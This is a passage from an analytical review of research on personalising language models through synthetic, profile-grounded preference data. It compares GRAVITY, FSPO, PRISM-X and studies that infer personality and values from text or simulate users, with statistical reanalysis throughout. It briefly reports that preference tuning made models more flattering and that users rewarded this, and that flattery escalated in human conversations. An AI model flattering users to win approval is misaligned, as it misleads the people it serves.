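The participants described themselves, so Dey and colleagues didn't have to infer their profiles from reviews. Each participant gave their gender and age group, picked three favourite genres from a list of nine, and completed the Mini-IPIP, a standard 20-item personality questionnaire. They also responded to 10 of GRAVITY's 150 value statements, and GPT-4o used these responses to predict the rest.

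For a participant like Helena, the profile would therefore start from her own statement that people should be free to choose for themselves. In the main experiment, GPT-4o had to infer that from a remark about a bakery. The human study shows that people like GRAVITY's descriptions when the profile starts from their own answers. It doesn't test profiles inferred from reviews, which would let the method work without asking anyone.

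The questionnaire also complicates the comparison with TriAgent, which normally works from a summary of a person's reviews. The description of the study mentions no reviews by the participants, so it is unclear what information TriAgent was given about them. If it was given less than GRAVITY, some of GRAVITY's lead may come from the questionnaire rather than from tuning.

Participants could mark passages they liked and explain why. A middle-aged Brazilian woman who strongly supports abortion rights marked a passage about a character who resists her family and makes her own decisions about her body, and wrote that she had long been passionate about feminism. A Japanese participant interested in other cultures marked a passage about Aztec festivals and wrote that the other descriptions hadn't brought this out as well. The method seems to have worked as intended in these cases, but Dey and colleagues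 selected the examples and don't report how often marked passages matched the profile.

The participants judged the descriptions by how interesting they were, not how accurate, and didn't read the books during the study. If GRAVITY gave a novel a feminist theme that it doesn't have, a feminist reader might well rank that description first and then be disappointed by the book.

### Invented users in training, real choices in use

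FSPO's human test comes closer to showing that synthetic preferences can help real people. Singh and colleagues trained their model on Roleplay, their dataset of invented people, then recruited 50 participants through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Each participant first picked the answer they preferred in each of a few pairs. The model used those choices to personalise its answers to 11 new questions, and participants compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The order of questions and answers was not fixed.

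People preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time over the untuned Llama model's, and 72.3% of the time over those of a model trained by SFT on answers from the same dataset. The reported margins of 1.9 and 1.3 points are too narrow for 95% intervals, since even 550 independent choices would give a margin of almost 4 points. But even if each of the 50 people is treated as a single observation, the first result is 68% ± 13 points, which still excludes an even split.

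It is less clear how much of the 68.2% comes from personalisation. FSPO had the advantage of both training and the participant's choices, while the untuned model received no information about her. Participants didn't see answers from an ordinary preference-tuned model or from an untuned model with their choices in its prompt, although both had done better than the untuned model alone in the automatic test.

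The researchers could have separated the two advantages with little extra work, because they had already prepared FSPO's answers for every possible combination of choices. They could have shown each participant the answer for her own choices next to the answer for somebody else's. Both answers would have come from the same trained model, so a preference for her own would have measured personalisation alone.

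Singh and colleagues chose to leave out politics and values, so their result supports synthetic training for tastes such as how to travel, but it offers little evidence about the beliefs that account for half of GRAVITY's pairs. With only eleven questions, a different set might also have changed the result.

### What a person's own feedback adds

In PRISM-X, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues measured how much individual human feedback achieves, which helps in judging synthetic pairs as a replacement for it. They invited back people who had rated model replies for the PRISM dataset in late 2023, and 530 of the original 1,500 took part in September 2025. These 530 lived in 52 countries, although the original sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

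Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same Llama, tuned with ordinary DPO on all PRISM participants' preferences.
- The individually tuned model used the same data but also learned a short code for each participant, equivalent in length to ten word fragments, which goes in front of her prompt.
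- The prompted model was an untuned Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a model with eight or 70 billion weights, and to a description with demographics alone or with a summary of their preferences by GPT-4o as well.

Participants completed four rounds, one each on any topic they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. The original data did not include the last topic. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from all four models and picked the best. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

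| Model | First choice (%) | Chosen, relative to base | Rating after conversation, compared with base (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8 | 1.46 times as often | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5 | 1.31 times as often | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0 | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7 | 0.80 times as often | −3.6 |

Two years after people had given the feedback, both tuned models clearly beat the base model on all four topics. But pooled tuning alone produced two thirds of the increase in first choices and three quarters of the increase in ratings. The individual code added 1.5 points to the ratings on a 100-point scale. Its effect was statistically significant for ratings, borderline for first choices and not significant for final rankings. It also added 10 cents to what people told Kirk and colleagues they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

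The small difference may partly reflect the topics people chose, since a pooled model can learn preferences associated with certain kinds of prompt. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised the same subjects. PRISM also has few ratings per person, and more feedback might make the individual code more useful.

All the training feedback for these models came from people's own judgements, not profile-grounded pairs, so PRISM-X provides a benchmark for synthetic methods but doesn't test them. The benchmark is demanding because a synthetic method has to beat both an untuned model and one tuned on many people's real preferences. GRAVITY's human study didn't include a model of the second kind.

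PRISM-X also shows that people are poor at telling whether a reply is personalised. After the opening message, participants picked the reply that felt most personalised to them, and in 79% of cases this was also the reply they liked best. The four models ranked in the same order on both questions. The pooled model therefore seemed more personal than the prompted one, although only the prompted one had information about the participant. Dey and colleagues report that their participants found GRAVITY's texts closer to their values and experiences, but people may say that about any text they enjoy.

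### Longer replies and poor prompts

The tuned models wrote longer replies, and people tend to choose longer replies. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the reply.

A rough calculation from these averages suggests that length could explain much of the difference in odds. The tuned models' replies were 49 characters longer than the base model's, which would multiply the odds by $1.57^{0.49} = 1.25$. The observed factors were 1.46 for individual tuning and 1.31 for pooled tuning, so most of the pooled model's advantage could come from length. The prompted replies were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would multiply the odds by $1.57^{-0.44} = 0.82$, so length could explain almost all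 of the drop to the observed 0.80.

Kirk and colleagues' own analysis, which adjusts for reply length, gives similar results. The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. In the first choices and final rankings, the prompted model was no longer significantly worse than the base model. They analysed first replies separately because causation can run the other way in a longer conversation, as people may write more to a model they already like.

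A longer reply may contain more help, though, so adjusting for length could remove a real benefit along with the padding. GRAVITY's human study provides sample screens and scores but no analysis that adjusts for length, so we can't tell how much length contributed to its results. Tuning also made the PRISM-X models more flattering, and people rewarded that too.

The failure of prompting also needs cautious interpretation. Kirk and colleagues used open models that were small by the standards of 2025, hadn't optimised the prompts, and warn that stronger models would probably do better. Average ratings differed noticeably between the versions of the prompt, although the paper calls the differences minimal and mostly reports the versions together. The average was 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the added summary, compared with 65 for the individually tuned model. The base model must have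 averaged about 59, so prompts with the summary seem to have done no harm and little good, while demographics alone lowered the rating by about 7 points.

GRAVITY's automatic test, with GPT-4o as the judge, found the opposite. Adding age, gender and country to the prompt raised the preference gain by 5 points. That test used book descriptions, not conversations about emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o was also playing a person described by those same three facts, so it may have rewarded signs of them that a real person would find irrelevant.

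### Personalised answers from newer models

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested prompting with more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took facts about real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paired them with requests from another dataset. After two stages examining the facts and their relevance, they had five models each answer the requests twice, once with the relevant facts and once without.

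Three paid annotators compared the two unlabelled answers side by side. For each fact about the user, they rated their preference from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the personalised answer. They judged 367 combinations of an answer pair and a fact, across 80 answer pairs, for a total of 1,101 judgements.

The personalised answer was no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. This figure includes ties, so people may still have preferred the personalised answer more often than the generic one. If 20% of cases were ties, for example, the personalised answer would have won 45.4% of the time and lost 34.6%, so it would have won 57% of the cases with a clear preference. The average rating was 3.18. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above 3, while those from two of the open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, scored below 3.

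This tests the effect of personal information more cleanly than GRAVITY's comparison with a publisher's blurb, because the same model wrote both answers and any advantage has to come from the facts about the user. People had also agreed by majority vote that these facts were relevant to the request, which removes one common source of error. The gain was small even under these favourable conditions.

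The same five models also served as judges, and all were more generous than the annotators, with average ratings from 3.41 to 4.02. Their ratings correlated with the human average at between 0.11 and 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That sounds poor, but the annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33. If that figure is typical, a fourth annotator would correlate with the average of the other three at about

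$$\frac{0.325\,\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.325}} = 0.44$$

so the best LLM judge comes fairly close to another annotator. That judge, Llama 3.3, was also the most generous of all. A judge can apparently identify the better personalised answers about as well as a stranger would and still greatly overstate the benefit of personalisation. Scores such as GRAVITY's 82.5% preference gain depend on the judge getting that overall benefit right.

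Zhang and colleagues suspected that judges reward answers that explicitly mention the user, for example by opening with a reference to the user's interest in machine learning. Several open models rated such answers higher. The annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 points between answers with and without an explicit mention, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated those with one 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned users more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more as judges, although this correlation rests on only five models. GRAVITY's description for the young Indian woman contains this kind of mention, as it recommends the book to readers who love excitement and connection.

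The study's main limitation is that the annotators were not the users. They judged what someone with a given interest ought to prefer, using requests that the user had never made. The real user might have welcomed a reference to her work that seemed pointless to an annotator, or found it intrusive. The models also received the facts only in their prompts, so the results don't show how the same facts would work for preference tuning.

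### Synthetic and real pairs for the same person

The four experiments differ in where the training labels came from and who judged the result.

| Personalised text | Labels used in training | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| GRAVITY's book descriptions | Worked out from participants' profiles | The participants themselves |
| FSPO's answers | GPT-4o's choices for invented people | Real people, after making a few choices |
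| Individually tuned model in PRISM-X | Participants' own ratings and other people's | The participants themselves |
| Answers with user facts in the prompt | No personal tuning | Three annotators, on behalf of the users |

No participant in these experiments compared a model trained on her real choices with one trained on choices inferred for her. That comparison would show what a user loses when a model guesses her labels. GRAVITY's 86.7% and PRISM-X's 31.8% can't be used to estimate this loss, because GRAVITY's figure is a share of two-way comparisons with a publisher's text and PRISM-X's is a share of choices among four models.

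A fair comparison would train both models on the same pairs of texts. Helena would label 45 pairs herself, and GPT-4o would label the same 45 from her reviews. One copy of a model would be trained on her labels and another on GPT-4o's, each alongside everyone else's pairs with labels of the same kind. Both would then write descriptions from identical prompts. A third copy, trained with another reader's real labels in place of Helena's, would show whether her own labels mattered. If she preferred the copy trained on her real labels to the other two, and those two did equally well, the inferred labels would have been no better for her than another reader's.

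Researchers could first test self-described profiles with PRISM, which already contains people's ratings, demographics and own accounts of their values. They could use these profiles to derive synthetic labels for the same replies that participants rated. Testing profiles inferred from traces would also require people willing to share their reviews or other history.

Such an experiment would need more participants than GRAVITY's or FSPO's did. In PRISM-X, when people picked one of the two tuned models first, they picked the individual one 52.7% of the time. If real and synthetic labels differ by as little as that, the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

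$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.527 - 0.5)^2} \approx 2{,}700$$

which is roughly five comparisons each from as many people as took part in PRISM-X. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, the true number would be somewhat higher. PRISM-X paid its participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total.

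## Checking inferred profiles against the people described

Asking people whether their inferred profiles are right takes fewer resources than training two models for comparison. Dey and colleagues did this in GRAVITY's human study. GPT-4o used each participant's answers to ten statements about their values to predict their answers to the rest of the 150 statements. Each of the 120 participants then checked five of the predicted labels. Participants agreed with 84% of the labels they checked, averaged over the four countries.

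### Agreeing with a label

Participants saw each statement with GPT-4o's label and answered yes or no to whether they agreed with the label. In one sample item, the label is "neutral" for the statement that making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life. A participant who would have picked "agree" on a blank form might still accept that label. People also tend to answer yes to survey questions regardless of content, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

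Suppose GPT-4o's labels are right in a share $a$ of cases, and participants accept all the right labels and a share $q$ of the wrong ones. The measured agreement is then

$$A = a + (1-a)\,q$$

With $A = 0.84$, the true accuracy is 77% if people accept 30% of wrong labels, and 68% if they accept half of them. At 68%, 48 of a reader's 150 verdicts would be wrong, twice as many as at 84%.

Neutral labels are easy to accept, so they may inflate the figure further, even though GRAVITY builds no pairs from them. If 30% of the labels were neutral and participants accepted 95% of those, agreement with the labels it does use would be 79%.

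The 84% also needs a baseline. Another sample item states that there should be more emphasis on developing technology, and GPT-4o's label is "agree". Most people probably agree, so a program that gave everybody this label would score well without using any information about them. Dey and colleagues don't report how well the most common answer to each statement would have done. If the most common answer fits 75% of participants on average, GPT-4o avoids only $(84-75)/(100-75) = 36\%$ of the errors made by always guessing that answer. If it fits 84%, the ten answers gave GPT-4o no advantage over this kind of guessing. The World Values Survey, which supplied 130 of the statements, publishes its results by country, so a rough baseline would need little new data.

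The researchers could have run a stricter test by having participants answer the five statements on a blank form and comparing their answers with GPT-4o's. This would have taken the participants no longer. When Dong, Hu and Collier compared GPT-4's answers with people's actual survey answers, GPT-4 got only 63.5% right, though it had just a description of each person to work from.

None of this tests the values that GPT-4o inferred from Amazon reviews. Ten answers on culture, politics and religion reveal a good deal about the other 140, because the statements overlap. For example, someone who says that men make better political leaders gives a strong hint about how they see a wife who earns more than her husband. Fifty reviews of thrillers contain much weaker hints. The labels also differ, since GPT-4o could answer "disagree" in the human study but only the vaguer "no support" for the Amazon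 readers.

### Facts taken from conversations

Extracting facts about people from their chatbot conversations is a closer parallel to reading reviews. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 list the lasting characteristics of 47 real users and 30 invented ones, based on their conversations. Three annotators then read the conversations and marked each of the 1,983 resulting attributes as sensible, uncertain or wrong.

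They found fault with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real. Invented users tend to state their preferences plainly, because a model wrote their conversations to include those preferences, whereas real people ask for help with whatever they are doing. A test on invented users therefore makes profile inference look easier than it is.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had doubted or rejected by the likely reason:

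| Type of error | Share (%) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9 | One request for a translation becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3 | Nothing in the excerpt supports the attribute |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1 | A fictional cover letter gives the user five years in marketing |
| Not a lasting characteristic | 6.0 | The attribute only describes the task at hand |
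| Other | 3.7 | |

A model can make the same mistakes with book reviews. It overgeneralises if it infers from one remark about a bakery that Helena values freedom. Reviewers also retell plots, so the model could mistake a character's opinion for the reviewer's.

The annotators often disagreed about what counts as a mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.314 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some people will accept "is learning French" after one translation and others won't. The annotators were also judging strangers, so they could tell whether a conversation supported an attribute but not whether it was true.

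The share of claims that count as supported depends heavily on how strict the standard is. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* built profiles from Bluesky posts and broke 50 of them into 1,288 claims. Claude Opus 4.8 found at least one supporting post for 88.2% of the claims, and a smaller human audit found support for 87.5%. But the instructions for writing the profiles allow reasonable assumptions, and one of their examples turns a post about taking 5,252 photos in a night into "Photography Lover". The post supports the claim in a sense, but Zhang and colleagues' annotators might well have called it an overgeneralisation, since the user could have been photographing a wedding for work.

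The same study also tested profiles on posts that had not been used to write them. A model was given a profile and a new post, and correctly judged whether that user had written the post 82.8% of the time. This is a better test because it requires prediction, but most of the success may come from matching topics. A profile that mentions Sydney property prices will help the model recognise the user's posts about them, even if it describes the user's values incorrectly.

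A true fact about a user may be irrelevant to their request. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators and five models label whether each of 3,969 attributes should influence the answer to a particular prompt. The annotators marked about 20% of them as relevant, and the models marked between 40% and 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. More than 60% of the attributes the models selected were irrelevant by the annotators' majority vote. Training that small model on human judgements raised the share of its selections that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%.

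Average kappa was 0.43 among the human annotators, 0.60 among the models, and only 0.30 between models and people. Asking a second model to check the first one's selection would therefore confirm many choices that people reject. GRAVITY has no step for choosing what is relevant, so it puts the same paragraph about a reader's values into the prompt for every book, whether it's a political memoir or a gardening guide.

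### Personality from text

Personality is easier to check because standard questionnaires exist. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, compared the two for 1,214 Italian Facebook users, most of them women under 26. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read up to two years of each person's posts and rated the Big Five traits from 1 to 7, ten times over. Even with all these ratings averaged, the correlations with people's own questionnaire scores were low:

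| Trait | Correlation with self-report | Correlation between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Neuroticism | 0.18 | 0.58 |

As with relevance, the models agreed with each other far more than with the people concerned. They were given the same posts and apparently drew the same conclusions from them, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a trait is right. The ratings also changed over time, and those based on one year's posts correlated at only 0.44 to 0.60 with those based on the previous year's.

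Part of the gap comes from the questionnaire, which has just two questions per trait, and answers to the two often don't match. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With the reliabilities that Marengo and colleagues report, this raises the correlation for openness from 0.31 to about 0.48 and for neuroticism from 0.18 to about 0.25. The correction is rough for such short scales. Self-reports may also be inaccurate because people describe themselves too favourably.

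Other studies report similar figures. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), earlier work found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts and about 0.25 to 0.40 for other written text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes a study in which the correlation reached about 0.45 when the chatbot's task was to assess personality. The chatbot did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant, which is closer to how people normally use one.

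The best results come from models trained on people's questionnaire scores. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interviews with 518 adults, who spoke about 3,000 words each on average. GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, produced weak and inconsistent results, much as other models had in the group's earlier study of the same interviews, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025). GPT-4.1 mini was trained on 80% of the participants and reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest. These figures come from the better of two training runs, and the results for extraversion varied noticeably between the two.

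Such a model may not recognise individual personalities. The participants came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and each group answered different questions. If the groups' average scores differ, a model could learn to recognise that someone is a firefighter and predict the firefighters' average score.

### What a correlation means for one person

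GRAVITY sorts each reader into "high" or "low" on every trait. If real and predicted scores follow the usual bell curve and the dividing line is the average, a prediction with correlation $r$ puts a person on the correct side with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Correct side of the average | All five traits correct | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
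| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.72 | 76% | 25% | 31% |

The third column assumes that the five traits are independent. The last column compares the prediction with assuming that everyone is average. The prediction's typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from that assumption.

At a correlation of 0.3, about two of Helena's five traits would be wrong. Each trait decides the labels of sixty pairs, so about 120 of her 300 personality pairs would train the model in the wrong direction. An extreme prediction isn't much more reliable. If her predicted openness is one standard deviation above average, higher than 84% of people, the best estimate of her actual openness is only 0.3 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from the 6th to the 98th percentile.

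A correlation of 0.3 can still be useful to someone who deals with large groups. A bookseller who sends an experimental novel to the thousand customers with the highest predicted openness will probably sell more copies than one who picks a thousand at random. This doesn't require any particular customer's profile to be right, but a description written for Helena depends on her profile being right.

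GRAVITY's accuracy on personality is unknown because Dey and colleagues don't report how well its classifier performs on book reviews. *From direct scoring to cue integration* stresses that personality inference depends critically on the kind of text, and a review of an engineering handbook probably reveals less about its author than two years of Facebook posts.

The GRAVITY paper gives no accuracy for age and gender either, beyond a reference to strong results in earlier work. The classifiers are named after the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of blogs by people aged 13 to 47. The corpus has no text by anyone over 60, so a model trained on it has no basis for assigning readers to GRAVITY's "senior" group. If each classifier were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right for only 64% of readers. GPT-4o then receives the predicted age and gender as facts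 when it infers the reader's values.

### From a country to a person

Ten of GRAVITY's 150 statements come from Hofstede's dimensions, which describe countries. Applying them to a person risks the ecological fallacy, the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups.

The simplest form of this mistake is to give everyone their country's average score. Suppose two countries' average scores for respect for authority differ by half a standard deviation, a substantial difference. About 31% of people in the lower-scoring country would still score above the other country's average. If you picked one person at random from each country, the one from the higher-scoring country would score higher only 64% of the time.

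A less obvious form concerns which attitudes go together. Hofstede's dimensions group answers whose averages rise and fall together across countries. Among individuals, the same answers may be unrelated or even opposed. In this invented example, 200 readers in two countries say whether they like family sagas:

| | Readers who respect authority | Other readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 44 of 80 (55%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 60 of 100 |
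| Country B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 40 of 100 |

Respect for authority and a liking for family sagas are both more common in Country A than in Country B, but within each country, readers who respect authority like sagas less than other readers do. A model that had learned the national pattern would recommend sagas to readers who respect authority, the group that likes them less.

GRAVITY has GPT-4o judge each reader separately instead of copying Hofstede's scores into profiles, which is a reasonable precaution. But where a reader's reviews contain nothing about authority, their country may still be the strongest clue. The second form of the mistake could also affect the human study, where GPT-4o had to infer all of a participant's other views from ten answers. If it has learned which attitudes go together from comparisons between countries, it may connect answers that are unrelated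 in an individual.

### Finding and correcting errors

Comparing each attribute with the text it came from can catch some errors. Zhang and colleagues first asked language models to do this, then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on the annotators' verdicts. The table shows how well the models detected attributes that people had found problematic. Precision is the share of flagged attributes that were problematic, recall is the share of problematic attributes that were flagged, and F1 combines the two.

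| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, annotators' instructions | 0.547 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4, improved instructions | 0.461 | 0.973 | 0.626 |
| Gemma 4, improved instructions | 0.496 | 0.877 | 0.634 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human verdicts | 0.591 | 0.926 | 0.726 |

The first row isn't in the paper. The other figures imply that about 35% of the test attributes were problematic, so a verifier that flagged every attribute would have an F1 of 0.52. GPT-5.4 did no better when given the annotators' instructions. When the instructions warned about overgeneralisation, it flagged about three quarters of all attributes, including many good ones.

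Of 1,000 attributes, about 353 would be problematic. RoBERTa would flag 327 of these and miss 26, but it would also flag 226 good ones. Only 6% of the attributes that passed would then be problematic, though RoBERTa would have removed about a third of the good ones.

Revising the flagged attributes avoids some of that loss. In a small test with 250 attributes, Zhang and colleagues sent the flagged ones back to the model that had extracted them. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. This is a large gain for little effort, though some of it may come from the model making more cautious claims. "Is learning French" might become "once asked for a French translation", which is easy to accept but doesn't help much with personalisation. And because the annotators weren't the users, the result shows only that the text supports the revised attributes better, not that they are more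 likely to be true.

Ryan and colleagues check their guesses against the user's own behaviour. In their method, SynthesizeMe, a model explains why a user preferred certain replies. The method tries ten sets of explanations, keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user, and has the model write a persona from it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% with no information about the user to 57.4%, and to 59.2% when a larger model had worked out the instructions for writing personas. The margins of error are about four points, and the 70-billion-parameter model didn't benefit.

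Profiles are hard to check because most users have made only a few choices. With five choices set aside for checking, a method that guessed at random ten times and kept its best attempt would get at least four of them right 87% of the time. GRAVITY's readers have each rated at least 50 books, which allows a better test. If Helena values freedom to choose, a profile that includes this should predict her later ratings of novels better than one that doesn't. Dey and colleagues could run this test without contacting anybody.

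Another remedy is to abstain when the evidence is weak. GRAVITY could do this easily, since it already leaves out statements with a neutral verdict. But this works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* reports that in one earlier study, the model's stated confidence in its personality scores matched its accuracy poorly. Zhang and colleagues discarded attributes with a stated confidence below 0.4, but many of the remaining ones were still problematic.

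Keeping only extreme predictions doesn't help much either if the predictions are weak. With a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual scores, someone whose predicted score is two standard deviations from the average is on the predicted side of the average 74% of the time. Only about one person in twenty has such an extreme prediction, so getting the error rate down to 26% would mean discarding nearly all the profiles.

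The remaining option is to ask the user, which may be less work than it sounds. Dey and colleagues limited their questionnaire to ten statements to avoid tiring people. At ten seconds per statement, all 150 would take 25 minutes, whereas labelling a thousand pairs at PRISM's pace would take about 26 hours. A shorter form could cover only the statements on which the reviews contain no evidence. Users should answer before they see the model's guess, to avoid the problem with the 84% check. The resulting 450 value pairs would still rest on the assumption that someone who agrees with a statement prefers the scene that illustrates it, but the values would come from users' own answers instead of being inferred from their reviews.

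## Comparing simulated people with real populations

Even when users state their values, a model that labels pairs still has to work out what someone with those values would choose. PRISM-X, in which 530 returning PRISM participants compared four models, also tested this step. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-described values and description of how an AI model should behave, and had it rank the same models while playing that participant. GPT-4o had much less information about GRAVITY's Amazon readers.

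The simulation had two main versions. In the transcript version, GPT-4o ranked the participant's conversations with the four models. In the conversation version, it received only the participant's instruction, such as to discuss something controversial, then held its own conversations with the models and ranked those.

### Agreement with one person

Kirk and colleagues measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If the two rankings put $a$ pairs in the same order and $d$ pairs in opposite orders, then

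$$\tau = \frac{a - d}{6}$$

Suppose a participant ranks the models 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst, and GPT-4o ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2. Both rankings put model 1 above the other three and model 3 above model 4, so they agree on four of the six pairs. They disagree on the other two, which compare model 2 with models 3 and 4. Tau is therefore $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

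People aren't perfectly consistent either, so Kirk and colleagues used participants' agreement with themselves as a ceiling. Participants had rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The researchers converted the ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the participant's ranking from the same trial. This comparison, across 1,855 trials, is the self-consistency baseline in the table.

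| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order (calculated, ignoring ties) | First choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, conversation version | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, transcript version | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o did better than chance, but its score was much closer to chance than to the ceiling. Chance is also a lenient baseline, because some models were more popular than others. Judging by the published odds, the individually tuned model came first in about a third of people's final rankings. Always guessing that model, with no information about the participant, would have been right about as often as the conversation version was.

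The ceiling is a slightly unfair comparison for the conversation version, because GPT-4o and the participant ranked different conversations. But giving GPT-4o the participant's opening message produced similar results. In the transcript version, GPT-4o and the participant ranked the same texts, and GPT-4o still failed to identify the participant's favourite in six out of ten trials.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

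The same simulation closely matches people when the rankings are combined. Kirk and colleagues used a statistical model to give each of the four language models one popularity score based on people's rankings and another based on simulated users' rankings. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 in the transcript version and 0.98 in the conversation version.

Each of these correlations is based on only four points, and much of the match comes from both groups preferring the two tuned models to the two untuned ones. The transcript version also ranked the model tuned on pooled preferences above the individually tuned one, which had a slim lead in the human study. A developer who relied on the transcript version would have learned that tuning helps but would have drawn the wrong conclusion about personalisation.

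A simple example shows how a simulator can be right about a group and wrong about its members. Suppose 100 readers choose between two descriptions of the lighthouse novel. Sixty choose the one about the period and forty the one about the romance. A simulator also assigns 60 readers to the period and 40 to the romance, but it has no idea which reader is which:

| | Simulator picks the period | Simulator picks the romance | Total |
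|---|---|---|---|
| Reader chooses the period | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Reader chooses the romance | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simulator reproduces the 60:40 split exactly, but it predicts only $36 + 16 = 52$ of the 100 readers correctly. If a developer used its picks as training labels, nearly half the preference pairs would be reversed, and comparing the totals with a survey wouldn't reveal the errors. A cruder simulator that picked the period for everybody would be right about 60 readers but would produce a 100:0 split.

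If a share $p$ of the group makes one choice, the simulator matches that share, and its picks correlate with people's choices at $r$, the proportion of people it gets right is

$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

With a 60:40 split, a correlation of 0.2 gives 62%, hardly better than picking the period for everyone. A correlation of 0.5 gives 76%.

### How the simulated users behaved

GPT-4o had trouble with individuals partly because it was sensitive to the order of the models. The order was random, so the favourite should have been in each position about 25% of the time.

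| Ranked best | Shown first | Shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, transcript version | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, conversation version | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Random order stops this bias from favouring any model on average, so it doesn't skew the popularity scores. The bias still affects individual rankings, many of which presumably reflect the order more than the participant's preferences. People and simulated users shared other biases, favouring longer and more specific replies to a similar degree. This probably helped the simulation recover the overall ranking.

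The simulated users also talked about different things from real people, tending towards familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised news from after GPT-4o's training or certain politically sensitive subjects, including abortion and UK immigration. The simulated users were also more like one another than real people were. Kirk and colleagues measured how far apart users' messages were in meaning, then compared the two groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. It was above 0.90 for every type of conversation. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most.

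Simulated users also kept repeating their profiles, whereas people seldom mention details such as where they live when asking about something unrelated. On a scale from 1 to 10 for restating demographic details and stated preferences word for word, simulated users averaged 3.62 and people averaged 1.36. For natural, informal writing, simulated users averaged 2.27 and people 7.28. A language model gave these scores, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain, but the gap in naturalness is very large.

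These habits changed how the tested models responded. In conversations with human users, when either side became more flattering, the other tended to do the same. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became slightly less so in its next reply. A test with simulated users can therefore be wrong about how a model will behave in long conversations with people, even if it ranks the models correctly.

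Kirk and colleagues call their simulator, GPT-4o with a written profile in the prompt, "relatively naive", and they point to newer methods that train simulators to match real users' behaviour. Their results therefore don't set a limit on simulation in general, but they are relevant to GRAVITY, which uses GPT-4o in much the same way.

### Matching survey averages

Surveys provide a broader comparison because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. Zollo and colleagues put their simulated users, the weighted mixtures of reward models, through OpinionQA, a set of American opinion questions. They scored the match with

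$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - W$$

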